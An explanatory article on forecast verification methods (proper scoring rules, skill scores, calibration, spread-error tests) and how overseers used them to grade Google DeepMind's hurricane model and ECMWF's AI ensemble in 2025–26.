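# Overseeing superhuman AI predictors when outcomes arrive late or are only probabilistic

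## What forecast verification is and why it can grade a better predictor

Forecast verification is the systematic comparison of many forecasts with what then happened. Meteorologists began developing its methods in the 1880s to learn how good their forecasts were and which of two forecasting methods deserved more trust. Forecasters of floods, epidemics and financial risk now use the same methods. The methods can also help people decide whether to rely on AI systems, some of which forecast as well as those people do, or better. From about 2022, machine-learning weather models began to rival the scores of the physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026, *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*). The person or body that must decide how far to rely on such a system is its overseer, and an overseer who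 predicts worse than the system cannot check a forecast by making a better one.

### Judging an answer and grading a forecast

AI safety researchers call this general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a 2022 definition of it as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs. Developers train and check many AI systems using human judgements of their output, which works only where people can tell good output from bad.

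People often can't correct a model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Unaided, the participants were right 55% of the time. After questioning a language model that they knew to be mostly right, they reached 71%. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. That model is now old, but a larger, more recent experiment had a similar result. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected human ratings on 3,957 safety-related items. On the items that the AI model got wrong, which are the ones where an overseer is needed, committees of three people were right 37% of the time. Committees whose members first saw a choice of candidate answers from the model were right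 on only 21% of those items.

Both experiments depended on an answer key that somebody else had prepared. A forecast can instead be graded against what happens, so the grader doesn't need to be good at forecasting. Someone who reads the rain gauge on Tuesday can grade the best forecaster alive without having any opinion about whether rain was likely. AI developers already use this method. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast real events, using the outcomes as the only labels and no human annotators.

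Delay and chance both make forecasts hard to grade. A forecast for 2040 can't be graded until long after the decision that depended on it. Even once the outcome is known, it may reveal little about a probabilistic forecast. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, the forecast may be exactly right even if it rains, since rain should follow three such forecasts in ten, and it may be badly wrong even if it stays dry. Ten outcomes don't settle much either, because anything from one wet day to five is unremarkable if the chance really is 30% each time. With a thousand independent cases, the count should fall between about 270 and 330, so a forecaster whose "30%" really means 40% would be easy to detect, with about 400 wet days. An overseer who needs hundreds of outcomes and must wait ten years for each can learn only from forecasts that run in parallel.

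### A score that a forecaster cannot game

Grading many probabilities calls for a rule that turns each forecast and its outcome into a number. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the standard one. The trouble with earlier schemes, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed, was that forecasters ended up "playing the system": they worked out which forecast would score well and issued that, whatever they thought of the weather. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

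BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated on occasion i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and states p. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and otherwise it is p². The average works out as

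q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 30% expects the lowest penalty, 0.21, by stating 30%. Stating 50% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and stating zero raises it to 0.30. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, the same person would expect 0.42 for stating 30% and only 0.30 for stating zero, so they would do best to state zero. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probabilities it believes, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse on average.

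The same formula explains how a weaker predictor can grade a stronger one. Let q now be the true chance of the event. The term q(1 − q) is then the part of the penalty that no skill can remove, and the overseer doesn't know how large it is. But it is the same for two forecasters who predict the same events, so it cancels when the overseer subtracts one average score from the other. The result is the difference between their average squared distances from the true chances, plus some luck that shrinks as the number of events grows. The overseer can make this comparison with just the two lists of forecasts and a record of what happened, without estimating q.

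Proper scoring rules all rank the true probabilities above any others, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives a penalty of −log of the probability assigned to what actually happened. If a single event happens that a forecaster had declared impossible, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, while the Brier penalty is 1. An overseer who is especially worried about confident mistakes may therefore prefer the logarithmic score, but should choose the rule before seeing the results. Developers often train AI models on the same score that is later used to grade them, and Bröcker and colleagues leave open whether this is circular.

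### Skill over a baseline

A Brier score of 0.14 means little until one knows how hard the events were to predict. Verifiers therefore compare it with the score of a baseline, a simple reference forecast that a useful predictor must beat:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

If it rains on 30% of days, a baseline forecast of 30% every day scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A forecaster who scores 0.14 on the same days has a skill of 1 − 0.14/0.21, or 33%. A skill of zero means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative skill means the overseer would do better to use the baseline.

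The usual baselines in meteorology are climatology, the long-run average for the place and season, and persistence, the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. Hurricane forecasters have their own climatological baselines. The choice of baseline matters. In Brier's example, it rained on three days out of ten, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, but nobody could have known the 30% in advance. A forecaster who used a long-run average of 20% would have scored 0.22. The difference is small here but can be large when conditions drift from the historical average. *Forecast verification*, the online guide of a World Meteorological Organization working group (JWGFVR), warns that skill scores are also unstable in small samples.

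Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, and for these the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most x, y is the value that occurred, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier penalty for the yes-or-no question "will it be x or less?", and the integral adds up these penalties over all thresholds. The result is in the units of the forecast. If a forecaster gives equal chances to 20°C and 24°C, any outcome from 20 to 24 scores 1 degree. If another forecaster predicts exactly 22°C, the score is the absolute error, which is 0 if 22 occurs and 2 degrees if 20 or 24 does. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is strictly proper, and lower is better.

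### Calibration, sharpness and Murphy's decomposition

One number can't tell an overseer what is wrong with a forecaster. Suppose that someone issues a chance of rain on 60 days, of which 18 turn out wet:

| Stated chance | Days | Wet days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 |

This forecaster is calibrated: it rained on 10% of the "10%" days, on 20% of the "20%" days, and so on. The Brier score is 0.14, against 0.21 for a constant 30%. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that any such score splits into three parts:

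Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration as the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of days and the share of those days on which it rained. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of wet days and the overall share, so it measures how well the forecaster sorted wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is the baseline's score, which depends only on the weather. For the 60 days the sum is 0 − 0.07 + 0.21 = 0.14.

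If the same forecaster sorts the days just as well but exaggerates, stating 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% for the four groups, resolution stays at 0.07, reliability rises to 0.013, and skill falls from 33% to 27%. An overseer who knows no meteorology can correct this by reading "100%" as 80% from now on. Relabelling can't fix poor resolution, because it doesn't supply knowledge that the forecaster lacks. Statisticians agree on what the three terms mean but, according to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), still dispute their exact form. The CRPS can also be split this way.

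Sharpness is how decisive forecasts are, regardless of the outcome. Sharper forecasts give probabilities closer to 0 or 1, or narrower temperature ranges. A forecaster can be sharp by always claiming certainty, or calibrated by stating the long-run frequency, such as 30%, every day, but it's hard to be both. For an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same moment, the spread-error ratio is a related check on whether the stated uncertainty is about the right size.

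Calibration is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because a forecaster ignorant of the process that produces the outcomes can choose its forecasts strategically and still pass the standard calibration test. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) reviews this result and similar failures of other tests. Comparing forecasters is more reliable. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a test for two forecasters, one of whom knows the true process. Either the test identifies the informed forecaster, or the two made similar forecasts, so confusing them does little harm.

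### Finley's tornadoes

The case that set off the study of verification shows what goes wrong without a baseline. From March to May 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions favoured tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
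| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy". Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Accuracy misleads here because nearly all the correct answers are easy ones, and because it counts a missed tornado and a false alarm as equal errors. If Finley had cancelled all 100 alarms, he would have lost 28 correct forecasts and gained 72. A forecaster judged on accuracy scores best by never announcing an event that is less than 50% likely, which for tornadoes means never announcing one. Yet Finley's alarms were informative, since a tornado followed 28% of them but fewer than 1% of the all-clears.

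Proper scoring ranks the two forecasters correctly. If we treat Finley's alarms as forecasts of 28% and his all-clears as forecasts of 0.85%, the frequencies that actually followed, his Brier score is 0.0153. This treatment is generous to Finley, since he could not have known those frequencies. A constant forecast of the base rate scores 0.0179, so Finley's skill relative to it is 14%. Always saying no scores 0.0182, a skill of about −2%. All three scores look much better than the rain forecaster's 0.14 because Brier scores for rare events are small even when the forecaster knows nothing.

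Finley's skill score depends on the measure used. Gilbert's own index gave 0.22, the philosopher C. S. Peirce's gave 0.52, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle's gave 0.14. The Heidke skill score, a later standard, is 0.36 in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather and climate research centre. All four scores are better than chance, but they don't show whether his warnings were worth having, which depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed tornadoes. JWGFVR accepts that airports may deliberately over-forecast fog for this reason, and notes that doing so worsens their squared-error scores.

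### What the method takes for granted

Verification needs many similar forecasts. Overseers get them by pooling cases across places and dates, but this can hide a predictor's failures in storms if it does well on ordinary days. Splitting the cases into groups leaves few in each, and fewest for the rare events that matter most. Even for AI weather models, which can be checked against new outcomes every day, Bröcker and colleagues found that evaluations had covered "one or a few years at best", a short period for the atmosphere.

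Forecasters must also record their forecasts before the outcome is known. Testing on past events (backtesting) is quicker, but an AI model's training data may contain the answers. The terms of the test should be recorded in advance too. Providers have an incentive to overrate their products, and Bröcker and colleagues warn that they can do so even with objective scores, by picking the variables and periods that make the forecasts look better.

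The overseer grades forecasts against a record of what happened, the ground truth, which can itself contain errors. Finley complained that his network of more than 800 reporting stations was too thin, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. Verifiers usually ignore errors in the record, which JWGFVR considers tolerable as long as they are much smaller than the forecast's errors. That gap shrinks as predictors improve, and once a model's errors are no larger than the record's, the overseer can no longer tell which of the two is wrong when they disagree.

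Finally, the forecast must not affect the outcome. Finley's alarms had no effect on the tornadoes, but a doctor who hears that a patient is likely to deteriorate will start treatment. If the treatment works, the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm.

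## Hurricane tracks: an AI model that beats the official forecasters

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues the official forecasts of tropical cyclones for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. In 2025 its forecasters began to consult an AI model from Google DeepMind, and over the season the model predicted storm tracks more accurately than they did. NHC found this in its own annual verification, in which it grades both the official forecasts and the models its forecasters consult.

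### How NHC verifies

Every six hours while a storm is active, NHC forecasts the position of its centre and its strongest sustained wind at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how NHC grades these forecasts. After the season, staff compare them with the "best track", a reconstruction of each storm's history. The track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 km). The intensity error is the difference in wind speed, in knots (nautical miles per hour). If forecasters issue a special update between regular forecasts, the original forecast still counts, so they can't improve their record by replacing a forecast that has started to go wrong.

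NHC then converts errors into skill scores by comparing them with a baseline model's errors. The track baseline, CLIPER5, is a statistical model that combines climatology with persistence of the storm's current motion and uses no information about the current state of the atmosphere. The intensity baseline, Decay-SHIFOR5, works similarly and also lowers the forecast intensity of storms that cross land.

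Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so raw errors can be misleading. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official five-day intensity error was 20.4 knots, 50% above the 2020–24 average, but the baseline's error rose by 90%, so official skill increased from 32% to 46%. Raw errors also make a new model look better than it is if it is introduced in an easy season.

CLIPER5's errors are only a rough gauge of forecast difficulty. In an unpublished NHC study of 1990–2009, they explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours but only 23% at 120 hours. NHC also has to run CLIPER5 on the information forecasters had at the time, because it does substantially better with the corrected positions from the best track, and every forecaster would seem less skilful by comparison.

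Verifiers also give the models no credit for data that arrived too late for forecasters to use. NHC releases its noon forecast at 15:00, but the noon run of the main American weather model isn't ready until about 16:00. Verifiers therefore take the 06:00 run, shift it so that its forecast for noon matches the storm's observed position, and grade the adjusted version.

NHC compares forecasters only on identical forecast cycles. This matters because DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 or the first five in the eastern Pacific. The official 48-hour track error in the Atlantic was 53.4 nautical miles over the whole season, but 49.2 on the cycles that all the models shared. DeepMind's error on those shared cycles was 41.4, which is 16% lower than the official error on the same cycles. Comparing it with the whole-season figure would have overstated the lead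 as 22%. In the eastern Pacific, the same mistake would have understated DeepMind's five-day lead as 13% instead of 22%. Comparing identical cycles doesn't show how a model would have done on the storms it missed.

### The best track is a judgement

Cangialosi and colleagues call the best track a "subjectively smoothed" version of the storm's path, because analysts deliberately remove wobbles too brief for a six-hourly record. Even when analysts know the position of a hurricane's eye very precisely, the best track may put the storm five to ten miles away, or more, because the eye's position at that moment was unrepresentative. NHC's forecasts therefore have an "error" even at the moment they begin.

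Smoothing affects every forecaster, so much of its effect should cancel in a comparison, but perhaps not all. Google trained its model partly on an archive of best tracks for nearly 5,000 storms, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model may therefore have learned to predict the smoothed path, while forecasters working in real time stay closer to the observed one. This could explain the model's entire lead of 0.8 nautical miles at 12 hours in the Atlantic, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of 15 miles at three days.

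### What happened in 2025

These are the average track errors in nautical miles, on identical cycles:

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
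| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" NHC in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. Whether "slightly" is fair depends on the measure. At 48 hours, CLIPER5's error was 191 nautical miles, which gives the official forecasts a skill of 74% and DeepMind's model 78%. The gap in skill is only four points, but the model's error was 16% smaller than that of the official forecasts. Skill scores differ little when both forecasters are far ahead of a weak baseline, so comparing their errors directly is more informative.

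It is harder to say how much of the lead was luck. The table uses 193 Atlantic forecasts at 12 hours and 59 at five days, but forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart tend to have similar errors, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of storms, which was about a dozen. A few long-lived storms could also explain why the model's lead faded after three days in the Atlantic but in the eastern Pacific began only at about two days and then grew.

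The model's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones in the Atlantic, but in the eastern Pacific their errors were 8% to 27% larger, depending on the lead time.

Forecasters also did better at detecting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which can leave people on the coast with little time to prepare. NHC measures this with the critical success index, the number of correct alarms divided by the number of times that rapid intensification was forecast, observed or both. (Finley's tornado forecasts would score 28 out of 123, or 0.23.) *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that, for the Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly in 2025, the official forecasts had a higher index than every model, including DeepMind's. But counting only storms that did intensify rapidly leaves out false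 alarms on all the others, which favours whoever forecasts rapid intensification most readily. Forecasters had also seen the models' output before they issued their own forecasts.

### Why accounts of the same season differ

Descriptions of the DeepMind model's first season vary widely in enthusiasm. Cangialosi and colleagues, in a preview written as the season wound down, mentioned only that "a few experimental models" had lower track errors than NHC at some lead times. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at a Miami television station, recalls in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) that he reported the model's "mind-boggling performance" during the 2025 season. He has also written that it beat NHC's track forecasts at most lead times that year.

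The March figures support Lowry on that point. The model had the smaller error at seven of the eight lead times in the Atlantic and six of eight in the eastern Pacific. His tone differed from NHC's mainly because he was describing differences in error, while NHC was mostly describing differences in skill. Revisions to the record explain little of the difference in tone. The preview drew partly on provisional best tracks and counted 246 Atlantic forecasts, compared with 240 in the final report, but that change is too small to matter much.

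Google DeepMind reports that its model gives forecasters an extra day, with three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That comparison mainly uses storms from 2023 and 2024. In NHC's 2025 table, DeepMind's three-day error in the Atlantic was 66.5 nautical miles. The European Centre's physics-based model had about the same error at 49 hours, and the official forecasts had it at about 63 hours. By this rough check, DeepMind's model gained close to a day over the European Centre's model and about nine hours over the official forecasts.

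The official forecast did not beat every individual model on tracks in 2025, contrary to Hogsett's general claim in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that it surpasses any individual model. His claim does fit NHC's Atlantic track results for 2023–25 as a whole, but that comparison leaves out DeepMind's model because it had run for only one season.

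### The 2026 season

The figures for 2026 are still preliminary. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled track errors up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model beat the official forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its intensity forecasts were again only as accurate as NHC's, and a weighted blend of models called HCCA did best.

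Hurricane Isaias then hit the Florida Panhandle on 9 October. Physics-based models had favoured a landfall further west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi, and predicted it a day or more too late. DeepMind's model came closest to the true location and, three days ahead, predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. HurriLab, a weather technology company, graded the ensembles with the energy score, which extends the CRPS to positions on a map. Lowry reports that DeepMind's ensembles came first, European and American AI ensembles next, and both physics-based ensembles a distant third.

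This was a striking success, but it was one storm. Hogsett, who founded HurriLab after leaving NHC, had warned in the National Weather Service interview against judging a new tool by a single success or failure. The full season offers more evidence, but mostly from the Pacific. The Atlantic had 10 named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, against an average of 14 and 7 (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026). The 30% lead therefore probably reflects the eastern Pacific, where the model was already 22% better at five days in 2025. It is unclear whether the model has overtaken NHC on five-day Atlantic forecasts. It was still ahead overall in Franklin's mid-October figures, and NHC's full verification should follow in spring 2027 if the agency keeps to last year's timetable.

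Between the seasons, Google replaced the version that ran for most of 2025 and increased the ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000. An overseer who relies on the 2025 results is therefore trusting one version based on the performance of another. On Isaias, at least, the current versions performed almost identically.

The graders also had ties to the model. Google DeepMind lists Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and Hogsett as co-authors on its August 2026 paper. They had little room to distort the basic result, since the forecasts were on record before the storms arrived, and NHC's staff had a competing interest in making their own forecasts look good. Outsiders can also repeat the calculations. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) used archived forecasts and found that DeepMind's model and NHC both had an average intensity error of 10.7 knots across the two basins in 2025. The team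 came from Cambridge and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has a rival model.

### Good on track, useless on intensity

That rival, ECMWF's AIFS, shows why a model that does one thing well shouldn't be trusted on everything. In 2025 it predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's model and better than ECMWF's physics-based model, WPLG Local 10 reports, but its intensity forecasts were worse than climatology. Allen and colleagues put its average wind-speed error at 28.9 knots worldwide and 39.7 knots in the North Atlantic, where NHC's no-skill baseline has a smaller error at every lead time. During rapid intensification, the error reached 71 knots.

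In nearly all of these errors, the model made the storm too weak. The average bias was −28.8 knots, almost exactly the size of the average error. Allen and colleagues blame a grid too coarse to represent the storm's core and a training method that blurs it. A model that must give a single answer when the core's position is uncertain can reduce its average error by spreading the strong winds over all the likely positions. This keeps the storm's centre in roughly the right place but removes its peak winds.

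The grid can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's model forecasts intensity well at a similar resolution, about 28 km. Google DeepMind says it is an open question how the model does this. Physics-based models can have the same weakness as AI models. ECMWF's physics-based model was among the better track models at four and five days in the Atlantic in 2025, but it had little or no skill on intensity.

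In August 2026 Allen and colleagues published a method for correcting AIFS's forecasts. They trained a second model on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict AIFS's error, then added the predicted error to its forecast. Adding 29 knots every time would not have worked, because the error was much larger in storms that strengthened quickly. On storms from 2025, held back for testing, the average error fell to 10.8 knots, statistically indistinguishable from DeepMind's 10.2. In rapid intensification it fell to 20.9, against 20.1 for NHC and 23.8 for DeepMind, but there were so few cases that the corrected model's 95% interval ran from about 15 to 29. All three still underestimated those storms by around 20 knots.

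An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, built the correction in a few hours and ran the evaluation, a backtest on one season, which the researchers then checked. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a prototype and lists a real-time version and stress tests as the next steps. During the 2026 season, forecasters using ECMWF's AI ensemble still had to treat its tracks as good evidence and its wind speeds as far too low.

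### What the beaten forecasters still do

NHC's forecasters would have done better at most lead times in 2025 if they had copied DeepMind's track forecasts. They could not have known this in June, because the model had never run through a live season. Its forecasts also sometimes arrived too late to use. The National Weather Service interview describes how forecasters test each AI tool before relying on it, then adopt it gradually as they learn its weaknesses. This caution made the 2025 track forecasts somewhat less accurate than they could have been, but a centre that had trusted AIFS on intensity with equally little evidence would have issued very inaccurate forecasts.

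Forecasters also combine models. Hogsett argues that AI and physics-based models make different kinds of error, which partly cancel when averaged. If two forecasts have errors of the same typical size with a correlation of one half, their average has a typical error 13% smaller than either. But at the same correlation, a plain average is worse than the better forecast alone once the other's errors are more than 30% larger. At 48 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, the next-best individual model had errors 57% larger than DeepMind's, so a plain average of the two would probably have been worse than DeepMind's forecast alone. A weighted blend such as HCCA can still gain from the weaker model, but it sets the weights from past performance, which a new model doesn't have.

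NHC's most debatable practice is moving its track gradually, even when models swing back and forth from one run to the next. WPLG Local 10 reports that NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to do this. A stable forecast is easier for officials to act on when they must order an evacuation. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had a much smaller average track error than the official forecast, but its track jumped around before settling on an eastward shift. The official track moved steadily east, and Franklin judged that it converged on the storm's actual path sooner.

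A steadier forecast can also be more accurate. Suppose the latest model run moves the predicted landfall 100 miles east, and later runs typically move it 40 miles back west. Moving the official track 60 miles east is then both steadier and more accurate than following the model. Moving it only 20 miles is steadier still, but leaves the track 40 miles short of the best estimate. Forecasters who can predict that they will shift the track further east tomorrow should already have shifted it today. An overseer can check archived forecasts for both kinds of error. Revisions that tend to reverse are a sign of overreaction, and revisions that tend to continue in the same direction are a sign of too much smoothing.

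Measured against the older models, NHC hardly had to choose between steadiness and accuracy. From 2023 to 2025, its four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts were both steadier and more accurate than those of the American, European and British physics-based models. That comparison doesn't include DeepMind's model, and no one has published an estimate of how much NHC's steadiness contributed to its falling behind that model.

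The gap between DeepMind's errors and the official ones still puts an upper limit on how much accuracy NHC gives up by keeping its forecasts steady. NHC issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds arrive and warnings about 36 hours before. At those lead times, DeepMind's advantage in the Atlantic was seven or eight nautical miles. The circle NHC draws around its 48-hour position, sized to contain two-thirds of its past errors, has a radius of 62 nautical miles. Even if steadiness accounted for the entire gap, most places would have received the same warning, so the trade seems justified there. It is harder to justify at four and five days in the eastern Pacific, where the gap in 2025 was 21 to 25 nautical miles, more than a fifth of the official error. Giving up that much accuracy could be right only if sudden forecast changes seriously harm evacuation planning, which track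 verification doesn't measure.

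## The European weather centre's AI ensemble: checking stated uncertainty against error

An ensemble forecast includes an estimate of its own uncertainty, which a single hurricane track does not, and one outcome can't show whether that estimate was right. ECMWF faces this problem with AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble that it has run beside its physics-based ensemble since 1 July 2025 and upgraded to version 2 on 12 May 2026. Four times a day, AIFS ENS produces 51 forecasts of the world's weather for the next 15 days. If 10 of the 51 predict frost in a town on Friday, the implied chance is about 20%. The national weather services that use such figures need to know whether the 51 forecasts differ from one another by the right amount.

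### The spread-error test

If an ensemble represents uncertainty correctly, the real outcome should behave like one more member. Leutbecher, in *Diagnosis of Ensemble Forecasting Systems*, derives a test from this idea. Suppose that the M members and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The outcome's expected squared distance from μ is σ². The ensemble mean's is only σ²/M, because averaging M independent draws divides the variance by M. The two deviations are independent, so their expected squares add up:

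expected squared error of the ensemble mean = σ² + σ²/M = σ² × (M + 1)/M

The overseer doesn't know σ² but can estimate it with the ensemble variance, which is the sum of the members' squared deviations from their mean, divided by M − 1. Over many forecasts, the mean squared error should therefore equal the average ensemble variance times (M + 1)/M. This is true even if the weather is more predictable on some days than on others, because the equality holds in expectation for each day.

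The factor is 1.02 with 50 members, which hardly matters, and 1.1 with ten. With one member it is 2, so even a perfect model's single forecast has twice the squared error of a large ensemble's mean.

Suppose a 50-member temperature ensemble has an average variance of 4, which is a spread of 2°C. Its mean squared error should be 4.08. If the actual figure is 6.25, a typical error of 2.5°C, the spread-error ratio is 0.8 and the ensemble looks overconfident. But other problems can produce the same ratio. If the forecasts are on average 1°C too cold, that bias adds 1 to the mean squared error. If thermometer readings typically differ by 1°C from the area average that the model predicts, that adds another 1. Without these two contributions the error is 4.25, close to the expected 4.08. The overseer should then correct the bias without changing the spread.

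ECMWF has long applied this test to its physics-based ensemble. It reports that between 1996 and 2014 that ensemble's errors fell at every lead time and its spread came to match them better. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) compared the AI ensemble with the physics-based one and found that the AI ensemble made smaller errors in most respects, but that its spread at first matched its errors less closely. Outside the tropics, the spread was too large for several variables, including the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns.

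The starting conditions probably caused the excess spread. ECMWF starts each member from a slightly different state of the atmosphere, and it had made some of those differences larger to give the physics-based ensemble enough spread. The AI model used the same starting states but made smaller errors, so it didn't need the extra spread. An overseer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the excess spread and read the AI ensemble's forecasts as less certain than was warranted.

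### Rank histograms

A rank histogram checks the same idea without averaging squares. The verifier sorts the 50 members from lowest to highest and notes where the observation falls among them. Each of the 51 places should come up equally often, so the histogram should be flat. The observation should therefore lie outside the ensemble in 2 cases out of 51, or about 4%. If the spread is too small, the observation falls outside too often and the histogram is U-shaped. Too much spread makes it dome-shaped, and bias makes it slope.

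The shape can point to a specific fault. *Vernier* (2026), which presents an AI model of local surface weather, uses a 64-member ensemble, so the observed wind should exceed every member in 1.5% of hours. It did so in 2.6%, which means the ensemble slightly underrepresented the strongest winds.

An outside test of AIFS ENS produced very different results from ECMWF's own. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared version 1 with the physics-based ensemble on wind speeds at 9,246 weather stations from September to November 2025. Both ensembles had strongly U-shaped histograms, a sign of too little spread, and the AI model's were worse. The AI model's CRPS was also about 4% worse. Both ensembles scored worse than a baseline made from each station's 50 most recent readings.

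These results don't contradict the finding of too much spread, which concerned conditions higher in the atmosphere. Lang and colleagues also found that the AI ensemble had much less spread than the physics-based one for most surface variables. In addition, a station measures wind at a single point, where hills and buildings affect it, while AIFS predicts for grid cells about 30 km across. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore comes from comparing a grid-cell prediction with a point measurement.

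A simple local correction removed most of the problem. For each station and lead time, Kocsis and Baran used the previous 60 days of forecasts and observations to fit four numbers that adjust the ensemble's mean and spread. Both corrected ensembles beat the baseline up to day 11, and the physics-based ensemble's advantage over the AI ensemble was statistically significant only for the first four days and on day 15. For a user with a few months of station records, this correction matters more than the choice between the two models.

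### How an unreliable ensemble can pass

An ensemble can pass these tests without any forecasting skill, just as a forecaster can be calibrated by always stating the long-run frequency. If someone draws 50 temperatures at random from past records for the date, the outcome will behave like a 51st draw, as long as the climate hasn't changed. The spread will match the error and the histogram will be flat, so the overseer still needs the CRPS or a similar score to measure skill. Leutbecher compared four physics-based ensembles from the winter of 2008–09 and found that the Canadian one had the most reliable spread a day ahead but also the largest errors.

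Opposite errors in the spread can also cancel out in the average. Suppose an ensemble's spread is 1°C on half of all days and 3°C on the other half, but its typical error is 2.2°C every day. The average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and the mean squared error is also about 5. The ensemble passes a check that compares these two averages, although it is overconfident on half the days and underconfident on the rest.

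To detect this, verifiers sort the forecasts by predicted spread, divide them into equal-sized groups and compare spread with error in each group. Three of the four ensembles in Leutbecher's comparison, including ECMWF's, had the fault in this example one day ahead, when their large predicted spreads were too large and their small ones too small. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) shows that the fault persists, with the world's main physics-based ensembles predicting their own errors only moderately well one day ahead, but generally well six days ahead.

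Only groups of forecasts can reveal a mismatch between an ensemble's spread and its error, because a single forecast can land close to the outcome by luck, even on a very uncertain day. For the same reason, even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between the two, as Whitaker and Loughe (1998) explain in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*.

Sorting forecasts by spread still misses some faults. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, simulated an ensemble whose members departed too far from normal conditions, with four times the variance of the real weather. Its spread matched its error and its rank histogram was flat. Yet when it predicted unusual weather, the outcome was on average only about 55% as far from normal as predicted, so it gave far too high a chance of extremes. They found the same pattern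 in Canada's operational ensemble, in five-day summer temperature forecasts for the south-eastern United States.

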